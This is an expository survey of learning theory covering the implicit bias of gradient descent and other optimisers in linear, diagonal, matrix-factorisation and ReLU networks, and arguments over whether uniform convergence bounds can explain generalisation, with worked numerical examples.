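In a few settings, researchers can derive low test error from the known behaviour of training. The simplest is the fully connected linear network. At any depth, gradient flow reaches the same maximum-margin classifier as in a plain linear model, so the generalisation bounds for linear models still apply.

Some networks with non-linear units also reduce to the linear case. Vardi reports that two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, converge to a linear classifier under several assumptions about the data. One assumption is that the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every training input x, the data also include −x with the opposite label.

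Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro studied leaky ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly orthogonal, and derived low test error from the KKT conditions themselves. The mechanism is clearest when the inputs are exactly orthogonal and have the same length. Suppose training changes only the input weights wⱼ of the hidden units, and half of the output weights are fixed at a and the other half at −a. Let α be the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative arguments.

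1. By the KKT conditions, each wⱼ is a combination of the training inputs. Because the inputs are orthogonal, wⱼ·xᵢ depends only on example i's own coefficient.
2. Units with output weight a are therefore active on the positive examples and have slope α on the negative ones. For units with output weight −a it is the other way round.
3. No coefficient can be zero, since the network would then output 0 on that example. Every example therefore has a margin of exactly 1, and by symmetry all the coefficients are equal.
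4. Let P be the sum of the positive inputs and N the sum of the negative ones. Every unit with output weight a has weights proportional to P − αN, and every other unit has weights proportional to N − αP.

The network predicts the positive class when (P − αN)·x > (N − αP)·x, which happens exactly when (P − N)·x > 0. Although it has many non-linear units, it classifies like a linear model whose weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

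Such a sum can predict well even when some labels are wrong. Suppose there are 100 training examples, five of them mislabelled, with a million input numbers each. The two classes have opposite centres, each about 32 from the origin, and every input number has random noise with standard deviation 1. The inputs are then nearly orthogonal, and the coefficients are nearly equal.

Averaging the 100 labelled inputs gives 0.9 times the true centre plus noise of about 0.1 in each coordinate. The score of a new input is about 900 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier almost never misclassifies one. Each training example contributes about 10,000 to its own score, which outweighs the 900, so the network fits all 100 training labels, including the five wrong ones.

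This guarantee does not rely on the norm. With orthogonal inputs of length B, the sum of the labelled inputs has a normalised margin of B/√n, so the main term 2B/(γ√n) of the linear margin bound equals 2, whether the labels are real or random. Test error is low because the KKT conditions make the network average its training examples, and the average points towards the true centres. Near-orthogonality and the simple class structure are both strong assumptions. Near-orthogonality requires far more input dimensions than examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images.

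## The case that gradient descent does not minimise the ℓ2 norm, or any norm

The ℓ2 explanation of generalisation requires training to end at a solution with small weights. Gradient descent finds such a solution in linear regression if the starting weights are small. In neural networks, the solution also depends on the architecture, the loss, the optimiser and the step size. On some problems, gradient descent makes every norm grow without limit.

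### Diagonal networks and the size of the starting weights

A diagonal linear network computes a linear function β·x but trains a different set of weights. In the version that Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, each coefficient is

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

and gradient flow on the squared loss adjusts u and v. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so β starts at zero whatever α is. The final β nevertheless depends on α, for the following reason.

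1. The gradient with respect to β is a combination of the training inputs, as in linear regression. By the chain rule, the gradient for uᵢ is the i-th entry of this combination times 2uᵢ, and for vᵢ it is the same entry times −2vᵢ.
2. Each weight therefore grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so its change is exponential. At any time uᵢ² = α²·exp(sᵢ) and vᵢ² = α²·exp(−sᵢ), where the vector s is a combination of the training inputs.
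3. Subtracting gives βᵢ = α²(exp(sᵢ) − exp(−sᵢ)).

If α is large, a small s is enough to fit the data, and exp(sᵢ) − exp(−sᵢ) is close to 2sᵢ. So β is itself nearly a linear combination of the training inputs, and the exact fit of that form has the smallest ℓ2 norm. If α is tiny, s has to be large, and the exponential turns small differences between the entries of s into large differences between the coefficients. The solution then approaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

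For a single training input (1, 2) with label 5, s has the form (c, 2c), and solving for c gives these results:

| Starting weight α | Final β | ℓ1 norm of β | ℓ2 norm of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.51 | 2.49 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved both limits and found the exact quantity that gradient flow minimises between them, Σα²q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2). For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, which gives the ℓ2 norm, and for large z it grows like |z| log|z|, which gives the ℓ1 norm in the limit.

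When only a few inputs are relevant, a preference for a small ℓ2 norm of β is the wrong one, because the ℓ2 solution needs far more examples than the ℓ1 solution. If r of d coefficients are non-zero, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. With r = 10 and d = 10,000, that is about 92 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants.

The ℓ1 limit can be hard to reach. In the two-layer model, α may have to be exponentially small, and training from tiny weights is slow because the gradient vanishes at zero. With three or more layers, a moderately small α is enough. In experiments with deep ReLU networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that the usual starting weights put the network at the edge of the kernel regime, where a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

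The balance between layers also matters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) analyses diagonal networks in which each coefficient is a product of weights from two layers. The quantity that separates the two regimes is 4α(1 + b²)/(1 − b²), where b is 0 if the layers start with equal weights and approaches 1 as one layer dominates. With b = 0.99, the network behaves as if its starting scale were about 100 times larger.

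### Small weights and simple functions

So far, this is consistent with the claim that gradient descent finds small weights. In the two-layer diagonal network, the sum of squared weights for a given β is smallest when, for each i, one of uᵢ² and vᵢ² is |βᵢ| and the other is zero. That smallest sum is Σ|βᵢ|, so the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm of the weights also has the smallest ℓ1 norm of β. Gradient flow finds this solution from a tiny initialisation.

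*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) makes this translation for other linear networks trained as classifiers. In fully connected networks of any depth, small weights mean a small ℓ2 norm of β. In diagonal networks with k layers, they mean a small ℓ2/k quasi-norm, (Σ|βᵢ|^(2/k))^(k/2). For k above 2, this favours zero coefficients even more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does, and it is not a true norm because it breaks the triangle inequality. In convolutional networks, small weights mean that the same quantity is small for the Fourier transform of β.

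Each of these networks can represent every linear function, and gradient descent favours weights with a small ℓ2 norm in all of them, but the functions it favours differ between networks. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) proves convergence for the diagonal and convolutional cases with fewer assumptions, though only to a stationary point of the corresponding maximum-margin problem.

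The starting weights can also matter in classification if training stops at a finite loss. Vardi describes a result on diagonal networks trained until the loss reaches a fixed value, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the starting weights are large relative to that value, the bias is towards solutions with a small ℓ2 norm of β, and a bias towards a small ℓ2/k quasi-norm appears only with much longer training.

Regression with deeper diagonal networks contradicts the small-weights claim. Woodworth and colleagues proved that gradient flow on the squared loss, with k layers initialised close to zero, still finds the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The solution with the smallest weights instead has the smallest ℓ2/k quasi-norm. These solutions can differ. Suppose there are three layers and two training examples, (1, −1, 0) with label 0 and (5, 5, 4) with label 10. Every exact fit lies on the line through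 (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.5).

| Exact fit β | ℓ1 norm | Smallest sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1.84 |

Gradient flow ends at (1, 1, 0), although weights with an 8% smaller sum of squares also fit the data.

In linear regression, gradient flow ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues found that in the two-layer model this holds in the two limits of α but not in between. As α shrinks, the nearest fit approaches the ℓ1 solution much sooner than the fit that gradient flow reaches does.

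These results weaken the simple version of the explanation less than they may seem to, because in every case so far some norm or quasi-norm describes the bias, and learning theory has generalisation bounds for the ℓ1 norm as well as the ℓ2 norm.

### Filling in a 2×2 matrix

Suppose we know some entries of a matrix and want to predict the others. We can write the matrix as a product W = W₂W₁ and run gradient descent on the two factors until the product matches the known entries. The product is a two-layer linear network, with the known entries as training data and the missing entries as test data.

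Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from tiny weights ends at the completion with the smallest trace norm, and proved it for a special case. The trace norm of W measures how small the weights that produce W can be, so the conjecture applied the small-weights explanation to matrices.

Razin and Cohen refuted the general idea that gradient descent minimises some norm, using a matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unknown and the other three entries are training data. Their proof tracks the determinant, which is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two.

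1. In a network of L layers whose starting weights are balanced between layers, gradient flow changes each singular value σ of W at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/L). The exponent is at least 1, so a shrinking singular value slows down and never reaches zero. The determinant therefore never changes sign.
2. If the determinant starts positive, x times the lower-right entry always exceeds the product of the two off-diagonal entries.
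3. As training fits the data, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the lower-right entry approaches 0. Their ratio, which x has to exceed, grows without limit.

When every known entry is within 0.01 of its target, for example, x is at least 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. Any norm of a matrix grows without limit if one of its entries does, so this single problem rules out every norm. Under common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half of the time, and making the starting weights smaller does not change its sign.

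The matrices that fit the data exactly show what gradient flow is trading away:

| Free entry x | Singular values | Trace norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.00 |

The effective rank is a smooth version of the rank. It equals 2 when both singular values are the same and approaches 1 as one of them dominates. The norm is small only when x is near 0, but gradient flow moves x towards very large values, where the effective rank is close to 1.

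The failure does not require the lower-right entry to be exactly zero. If that entry is 0.1, a positive determinant requires x to be at least 10 in the limit, which gives a trace norm of at least 10.1. The smallest possible trace norm is 2, at x = 0.1. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the free entry grew along the predicted curve as the loss fell, but the growth eventually weakened. Smaller steps, smaller starting weights and more layers delayed this weakening.

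The theorem concerns linear networks trained with the squared loss, and it does not cover the case where the determinant starts negative. It is compatible with the margin theorem of Lyu and Li, which concerns the direction of the weights in classification, where the weights go to infinity anyway. The example does rule out a general law that gradient descent is biased towards small norms.

### Rank as the alternative

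Arora and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that no norm would describe the implicit bias of matrix factorisation. In the mechanism they proposed, a singular value σ grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/L) in a factorisation with L layers, so large singular values grow faster than small ones. If the gradient pushes singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 equally, the larger one grows 10 times as fast with two layers, 22 times as fast with three, and nearly 100 times as fast in a very deep network. The final matrix therefore tends to have a few large singular values and many negligible ones, making it approximately low-rank. In their experiments, deeper factorisations recovered low-rank matrices more accurately.

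Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the process in more detail for W = UUᵀ. The simplest case is a fully known target matrix with eigenvalues μᵢ and a start of α times the identity. Each eigenvalue of W then follows

σᵢ(t) = αμᵢ / (α + (μᵢ − α)·exp(−2μᵢt)),

which stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to μᵢ. With α = 10⁻⁶ and target eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the first reaches half its final value at t = 1.9 and the second at t = 6.9. For most of the time in between, W has a rank of almost exactly one.

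Li and colleagues found that gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialisation follows the same path as an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm first fits the data as well as it can with a rank-one matrix, and raises the rank limit by one only when it gets stuck above the minimum loss. Their proof needs only mild conditions for the first phase, but further technical assumptions for the later ones. The algorithm is a heuristic, so it does not always find the lowest possible rank.

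They used it to build a 4×4 counterexample to the trace-norm conjecture in which the weights stay finite. Entry (1, 3) is 1, entries (1, 4) and (2, 3) are 100, the matching entries across the diagonal have the same values, and the rest are unknown. The completion with the smallest trace norm has rank 2 and a trace norm of 400. Gradient flow instead reaches the rank-one matrix built from the vector (1, 100, 1, 100), whose trace norm is 20,002. The unknown entry (2, 4) is 1 in the first completion and 10,000 in the second. Neither value is better in itself, because the known entries don't determine whether the true matrix has rank one.

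The size of the starting weights matters too. Woodworth and colleagues report that a factorisation with large starting weights, or a very wide one whose starting weights do not shrink fast enough with width, stays in the kernel regime and minimises the sum of squared entries of W. That solution sets every unknown entry to zero, which is useless for prediction.

Razin and Cohen proposed that some notion of rank may be key to generalisation in deep learning, and found a similar preference for low rank in a factorisation of higher-dimensional arrays, which corresponds to a certain non-linear network. The results for ReLU networks are mixed. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) studied two-layer networks with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples with the squared loss. There is always an exact fit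 whose first layer has rank one. In that fit, the two hidden units have opposite weight vectors, and each is active on only one example.

Gradient flow does not find that fit when the inputs are more than 90 and less than 180 degrees apart, the two target vectors are not parallel and the starting weights are small. Once a unit is active on only one example, its weight vector moves only along that example's input. Each unit therefore ends up pointing roughly towards the input it is active on, and since the inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, the two units are not opposite each other. If training reaches zero loss, the first layer has rank two.

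Timor and colleagues also ran gradient descent 288 times on two inputs about 90.6 degrees apart. The loss became negligible in 79 runs, and none of the resulting networks was close to rank one. The only nonzero rank below full rank for a 2×2 matrix is one, so this result is a counterexample to a general law rather than evidence about large networks.

Their results on deep networks do link small norm to low rank. Suppose the labels in a regression problem are non-negative, and at least one input of length at most 1 has a label of 1 or more. If a network with k layers, each of Frobenius norm at most B, fits the data, then in the smallest-norm fit with K > k layers, the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm, averaged over the layers, is at least (1/B)^(k/K). The ratio is 1 only for a rank-one matrix. With B = 5 and k = 3, the bound is 0.85 for 30 layers and 0.98 for 300.

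The extra layers let the network spread its norm until each layer has a Frobenius norm barely above 1. To produce an output of at least 1, the layers must on average not shrink the signal, so almost all of each layer's norm must be in one direction. Low rank in deep networks can therefore be a consequence of small weights instead of an alternative to them. But the theorem assumes the smallest-norm solution, which weight decay favours but gradient flow on the squared loss need not reach.

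### A single ReLU neuron

In regression, even one ReLU neuron is too complicated for an exact description. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, considered f(x) = max(0, w·x), trained by gradient flow from zero on three examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. The third weight, s, can be zero or any negative number, because the neuron's input on the third example is then zero or negative and its output is 0, as required. The smallest-norm fit is (5, −1, 0), but the fit that gradient flow finds depends on γ. The third weight ends at 0 for γ = 0, and at about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

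This happens because the second weight rises early in training, although its final value is −1, and makes the output on the third example positive. Training corrects this error by lowering both the second and third weights. Later the second weight turns negative and the neuron becomes inactive on the third example. The third weight then stops changing, so its final value still reflects the correction of an error that no longer exists.

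If some function R of the weights described the bias, gradient flow would always end at the exact fit with the smallest R. The fits for γ = 0 and γ = 5 are both exact in both problems, so R would have to be equal at the two points. By rotating and rescaling the data, Vardi and Shamir obtained enough such pairs to link any two non-zero weight vectors. R would therefore have the same value at all of them and could not determine which exact fit gradient flow reaches.

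This result rules out exact descriptions of the bias, but it does not show that the norm is far from the minimum. The fit for γ = 5 has norm 5.103, less than 0.1% above the minimum of 5.099. Vardi and Shamir also proved that if gradient flow from zero converges to an exact fit, the norm of that fit is at most twice the minimum. To prove this, let w* be the exact fit with the smallest norm.

1. On each example, the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the error w makes has the same sign as w·x − w*·x, or is zero.
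2. Gradient flow therefore never moves away from w*, and the final weights are no further from w* than the start was.
3. The start is zero, so this distance is at most ‖w*‖, and the norm of the final weights is at most 2‖w*‖.

A factor of 2 is harmless for the second half of the argument, since four times as many examples make up for it.

If the activation always increases, as leaky ReLU does, a single neuron ends exactly at the nearest fit. If a ReLU neuron also has a trainable output weight, so that the network is v·max(0, w·x), a function of the weights can capture only that |v| and ‖w‖ stay equal, although this proof relies on an assumption that Vardi and Shamir checked only numerically. The factor of 2 applies to the neuron without an output weight, so it is not a guarantee for networks.

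### Replies from high-dimensional data

In the three-example problem above, fitting one example strongly affects the neuron's input on the others. Random inputs in high dimensions hardly interact in this way. Vardi reports that Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in 2022 that when the training inputs are exactly orthogonal, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network with suitable starting weights reaches the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, counting all the weights. With orthogonal inputs, fitting one example doesn't change the neuron's input on another, so training has none of the lasting effects that keep it from the minimum in the three-example problem.

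Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, replaced exact orthogonality with random high-dimensional inputs and arbitrary labels of bounded size. They trained the input weights of one or two ReLU neurons by gradient descent with small finite steps. With high probability, the distance between the final weights and the smallest-norm solution is of order

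√(n/‖λ‖₁),

where n is the number of examples and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the variances of the inputs along their main directions. For inputs with d independent entries of variance 1, ‖λ‖₁ is simply d. With 100 examples and a million dimensions, the distance is about 0.01, up to a constant.

Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close but not identical, and prove that the distance between them is no smaller than this order. But the smallest-norm solution is itself short. The inputs are nearly orthogonal with squared length about ‖λ‖₁, so if the labels have size about 1, the solution that fits the positive ones has length about √(n₊/‖λ‖₁), where n₊ is the number of positive labels. If half of the labels are positive, the gap shrinks at the same rate as the solution. So relative to the size of the weights, the result confirms that gradient descent minimises the ℓ2 norm up to a constant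 factor, much as Vardi and Shamir's bound does.

The conditions are also hard to meet, because the effective number of input dimensions has to exceed a large constant times n². For CIFAR-10 that is more than 2.5 billion dimensions, but the images have only 3,072.

### Adam and Muon maximise other margins

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given ℓ2 length. Other optimisers measure step length differently, which changes the solution they favour. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyses networks trained as classifiers with the logistic or exponential loss. It shows that the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of reaching a margin of 1 with the smallest norm, and that the optimiser determines which norm.

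| Optimiser | Update | Norm that it keeps small |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Follows a running average of the gradient | ℓ2 norm of all weights |
| Signum | Moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the average | ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute weight) |
| Adam | Divides each weight's average gradient by its recent size | ℓ∞ norm |
| Muon | Sets all singular values of each layer's average gradient to 1 | Largest spectral norm of any layer |

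Combining Muon with Signum or Adam gives a hybrid of the two norms.

The difference can change predictions, as in a linear classifier trained on one example, the input (1, 2) with label +1. Gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2), while Adam and Signum move both weights equally, along (1, 1). On the new input (3, −2), the first direction gives a score of −1 and the second gives +1, so the two classifiers predict different classes.

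The theorems assume that the network is homogeneous and smooth in its weights, which excludes the ReLU but allows its higher powers. They also assume that the step size decays, for instance like 1/t, and that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin. The analysis of Adam leaves out the small constant that practitioners add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An earlier analysis included the constant and found a bias towards the ℓ2 margin, because the gradients eventually become smaller than the constant. Gronich and Vardi consider it more realistic to leave the constant out, since it is typically negligible throughout real training. In their experiments, as in the theory, the optimiser determined which margin grew.

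The explanation works only if the optimiser's bias and the generalisation bounds both use the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and these results show that the biases of Adam and Muon use other norms. A layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights that all have absolute value 0.01 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and a Frobenius norm of 10. Adam's bias does not discourage such a layer, and Muon's does not discourage a layer with many equal singular values, although both kinds of layer make the bounds based on Frobenius norms large.

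Gronich and Vardi note that Adam, its variant AdamW and Muon are used almost universally to train large language models and vision transformers. If those models generalise because of an implicit bias, it is probably not the ℓ2 bias of gradient descent. Although AdamW includes explicit weight decay, Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that it converges to KKT points of the loss under a limit on the ℓ∞ norm rather than the ℓ2 norm.

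### Large steps

Most of the results above assume gradient flow or very small steps, but practitioners use larger ones. A large step size adds its own bias, because gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that curves too sharply. Near a minimum in one dimension, the loss is approximately ½hw², where h is the curvature and w is the displacement from the minimum, and a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. In general, gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η.

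This bias can favour small weights where gradient flow does not. Suppose a network with two weights computes uvx and is trained on a single example with input 1 and label 1, using the loss ½(uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 fits exactly, and the sharpness there is u² + v², the squared parameter norm. Gradient flow started near (10, 0) ends near (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is about 100. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 cannot settle there, because the stability limit 2/η is 10. If it settles at all, the squared norm of its weights is at most 10.

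Vardi describes similar effects in larger models. In diagonal linear networks, large steps can lead to the smallest ℓ1 norm of β on data where small steps lead to the smallest ℓ2 norm, provided the inputs do not average to zero. In linear networks and matrix factorisation, large steps favour layers of equal size. Stochastic gradient descent with random noise added to the labels also finds sparse solutions in diagonal networks, even from large starting weights. All of these results are for regression with the squared loss.

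Cohen and colleagues found that real training often reaches the stability limit. In several architectures, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered around that value, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability. It occurred with both squared and cross-entropy loss, and standard convergence proofs do not cover it.

A limit on sharpness restricts the weights, but the same function can be represented by both sharp and flat weights. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function with sharpness 2 and about 100. The limit therefore rules out a function only if all the weights that represent it are too sharp. The flattest weights with uv = c have sharpness 2|c|, so a step size of η rules out every c with |c| > 1/η. Vardi reports a comparable result for two-layer ReLU networks with one input,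 in which large steps limit a weighted version of ∫|f″(x)|dx. The unweighted integral measures the size of the smallest weights needed to represent f.

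## The case that bounds over low-norm networks cannot explain generalisation

Norm-based bounds for deep networks are enormous, and Nagarajan and Kolter argue that a better norm or a sharper proof will not always help. In the problems they construct, gradient descent generalises almost perfectly, yet every uniform convergence bound on the generalisation gap is close to 100%.

### A classifier that fails on a mirror image of its training data

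Their simplest example is a linear classifier for two equally likely classes. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is far larger than the number of training examples n. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent of the label and of each other. Each is normally distributed with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is close to 32.

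The weights start at zero. Training makes one pass over the data and takes a gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase its margin, y·(w·x). The gradient of the margin is yx, so the final weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. In this sum, the signal parts all point the same way and add up to 2nu, while the noise parts add up to a random vector.

Now take each training example, keep its label and signal, and multiply its noise by −1. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the margins are:

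| Input | Contribution of signal | Contribution of noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about +32 | about 36 |
| New input | 4 | random, with standard deviation 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The weights include each training example's noise vector, which adds its squared length to that example's margin. A new input's noise is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so it barely affects that input's margin. The classifier therefore misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new inputs, but it misclassifies every example in the reversed copy.

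A normal variable with mean zero has the same distribution as its negative, so the original training set and its reversed copy are equally likely to be drawn.

### Why even the tightest two-sided bound fails

Uniform convergence bounds usually limit the difference between test and training error in both directions, and a smaller set of functions gives a better bound. To get the smallest set that could still be useful, Nagarajan and Kolter discard unlikely training sets with total probability δ and keep only the classifiers that gradient descent produces on the rest. The bound is then the largest difference between test and training error over every pairing of these classifiers with the remaining training sets.

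Their theorem says that, for D above a large constant times n log n, this bound is at least 1 − ε, although the classifiers have test errors of at most ε. The proof counts the ways in which a random training set S could fail to cause trouble:

1. S is among the discarded sets, with probability at most δ.
2. The reversed copy S′ is among the discarded sets. S′ has the same distribution as S, so this probability is also at most δ.
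3. The classifier trained on S has a test error above ε, with probability at most δ.
4. The classifier trained on S gets some example in S′ right, with probability less than δ.

For δ up to 1/4, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so for some S none of the four events occurs. The classifier trained on that S has a test error of at most ε and an error of 100% on S′, which is still one of the allowed training sets. The two errors differ by at least 1 − ε.

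For any one classifier, the bad data set is very unlikely. The chance that 1,000 fresh examples would all be among the 4 in 100,000 that it gets wrong is below 1 in 10^4000. But each classifier has its own bad data set, and a uniform bound must discard the same sets for all of them. Nearly every training set is the bad set of the classifier trained on its mirror image, so discarding every bad set would mean discarding almost all training sets.

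Every classifier in the set predicts well, so the failure does not come from poor classifiers that a more careful analysis of implicit bias could exclude. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that fixing the signal weights at their learned value and letting only the noise weights vary would not help either.

### The ℓ2 bound is a constant

The ordinary norm-based bound fails here in a simpler way. The squared length of the signal weights is 4n and that of the noise weights is about 32n, so the weight vector has length 6√n. It grows with the square root of the sample size, which cancels the √n in the denominator of the linear margin bound. With inputs of length about 5.66 and training margins of about 36, the main term of that bound is

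2 × 6√n × 5.66 / (36√n) ≈ 1.9,

whatever n is. More data never makes the bound informative. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that the norms of real networks grow with the size of the training set.

The norm barely distinguishes this classifier from a useless one. If we delete the signal weights, the noise weights still fit every training example, with margins of about 32 and a norm of 5.66√n. The main term of the bound rises only from 1.9 to 2.0, but the classifier now guesses at random on new inputs. If we instead delete the noise weights and measure only the signal part of the inputs, the main term falls to 2/√n, or about 0.06 for 1,000 examples.

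The example depends on the signal getting weaker as n grows. If the length of u stays at 1/√1,000 while the training set grows to 10,000 examples, the signal contributes 40 to each margin. That outweighs the −32 from the reversed noise, and the classifier gets nearly all of the reversed copy right. The theorem therefore describes data whose signal is too weak, at each sample size, to outweigh the reversed noise.

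### Two concentric spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a neural network trained in the standard way, on data without separate noise coordinates. One class was spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the other over a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units by stochastic gradient descent until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

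As the training set size n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The bad data set is the training set with every point moved straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and given that sphere's label. It has the same distribution as a fresh training set, but the network misclassified every point in it, even when it contained about 60,000 points.

Their plots of the decision boundary suggest why. Around a random test point, the boundary usually runs correctly between the two spheres. Around a training point, it bends so far that the nearest point on the other sphere is misclassified. That point is only 0.1 from the training point, whereas two random points on the unit sphere are typically 1.4 apart, so new inputs almost never land in the distorted regions.

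This part of the evidence is an experiment on one artificial task, but Nagarajan and Kolter also prove a version for an infinitely wide network with exponential units and a frozen hidden layer. In that version, the number of input dimensions only has to grow like log n, which removes the most unrealistic condition of the linear example. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training data.

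### One-sided bounds and weight decay

The theorem covers only two-sided bounds, as Nagarajan and Kolter say. A guarantee on test error only needs to show that test error does not exceed training error by much. The pairs that cause trouble in the proof have low test error and high error on the reversed copy, so a one-sided bound could hold despite them.

This gap is real but hard to use. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, observe that a good one-sided bound always exists when an algorithm generalises, since we can take the set of its typical outputs. But proving the bound this way requires already knowing that those outputs generalise, so it doesn't explain why they do. In practice, existing techniques control both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that this includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one-sided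 form.

Nagarajan and Kolter also allow that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It would not work in their linear example, because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths. Minimising the squared loss with an ℓ2 penalty therefore shortens the weights but barely changes their direction, and the reversed copy is still misclassified. Uniform convergence may work for other regularised networks, but Zhang and colleagues' puzzle was about networks that generalise without explicit regularisation.

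### Bounding a simpler predictor nearby

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor and apply it to a different one, which they call a surrogate. The generalisation gap of the trained predictor is the sum of three differences:

- the test error of the trained predictor minus that of the surrogate
- the generalisation gap of the surrogate
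- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the trained predictor

A good surrogate makes slightly more training errors than the trained predictor but belongs to a set that uniform convergence can handle.

They illustrate this with inputs that are strings of bits. The learned classifier errs only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training input. With 100 bits and 1,000 training examples, its test error is practically zero, but the worst gap over the set of such classifiers is practically 1, for the same reason as before. To build the surrogate, they discard the first k bits of each training input and average over all the ways of filling them in. For k = 30, their theorem bounds the expected generalisation gap of the original classifier at about 0.001%.

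In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the obvious surrogate is the classifier without its noise weights. They had considered it and objected that a bound on it would not explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues' method requires a separate argument that the two classifiers have similar test errors, which is easy here because the noise weights hardly affect predictions on new inputs. Uniform convergence then explains why the surrogate generalises, and the separate argument explains why the original classifier does too.

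For linear regression with noisy labels, their surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. They also prove that the original fits do not belong to any set with a useful two-sided bound, so on this point they agree with Nagarajan and Kolter. They first claimed results under slightly weaker conditions than earlier work on the same problem, but restated them under that work's conditions after a reader found an error. The defence is therefore a different proof of a known result. It also reveals little about the ℓ2 norm, since the method does not require the surrogate or the original to have small weights.

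### When fitting noise is harmless

The replies that rely on the norm concern minimum-norm linear regression with noisy labels. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when overfitting is benign in this setting.

The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the main directions. Ignoring the k largest, two quantities measure how many directions the rest amount to:

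rₖ = Σλᵢ / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the sums run over i > k. If m equal variances remain, both quantities equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, up to constants, the error that label noise of variance σ² adds to the predictions is

σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second is the error from fitting the noise using the remaining directions, and it is small if far more than n of them have similar variances. Their lower bound has the same form, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

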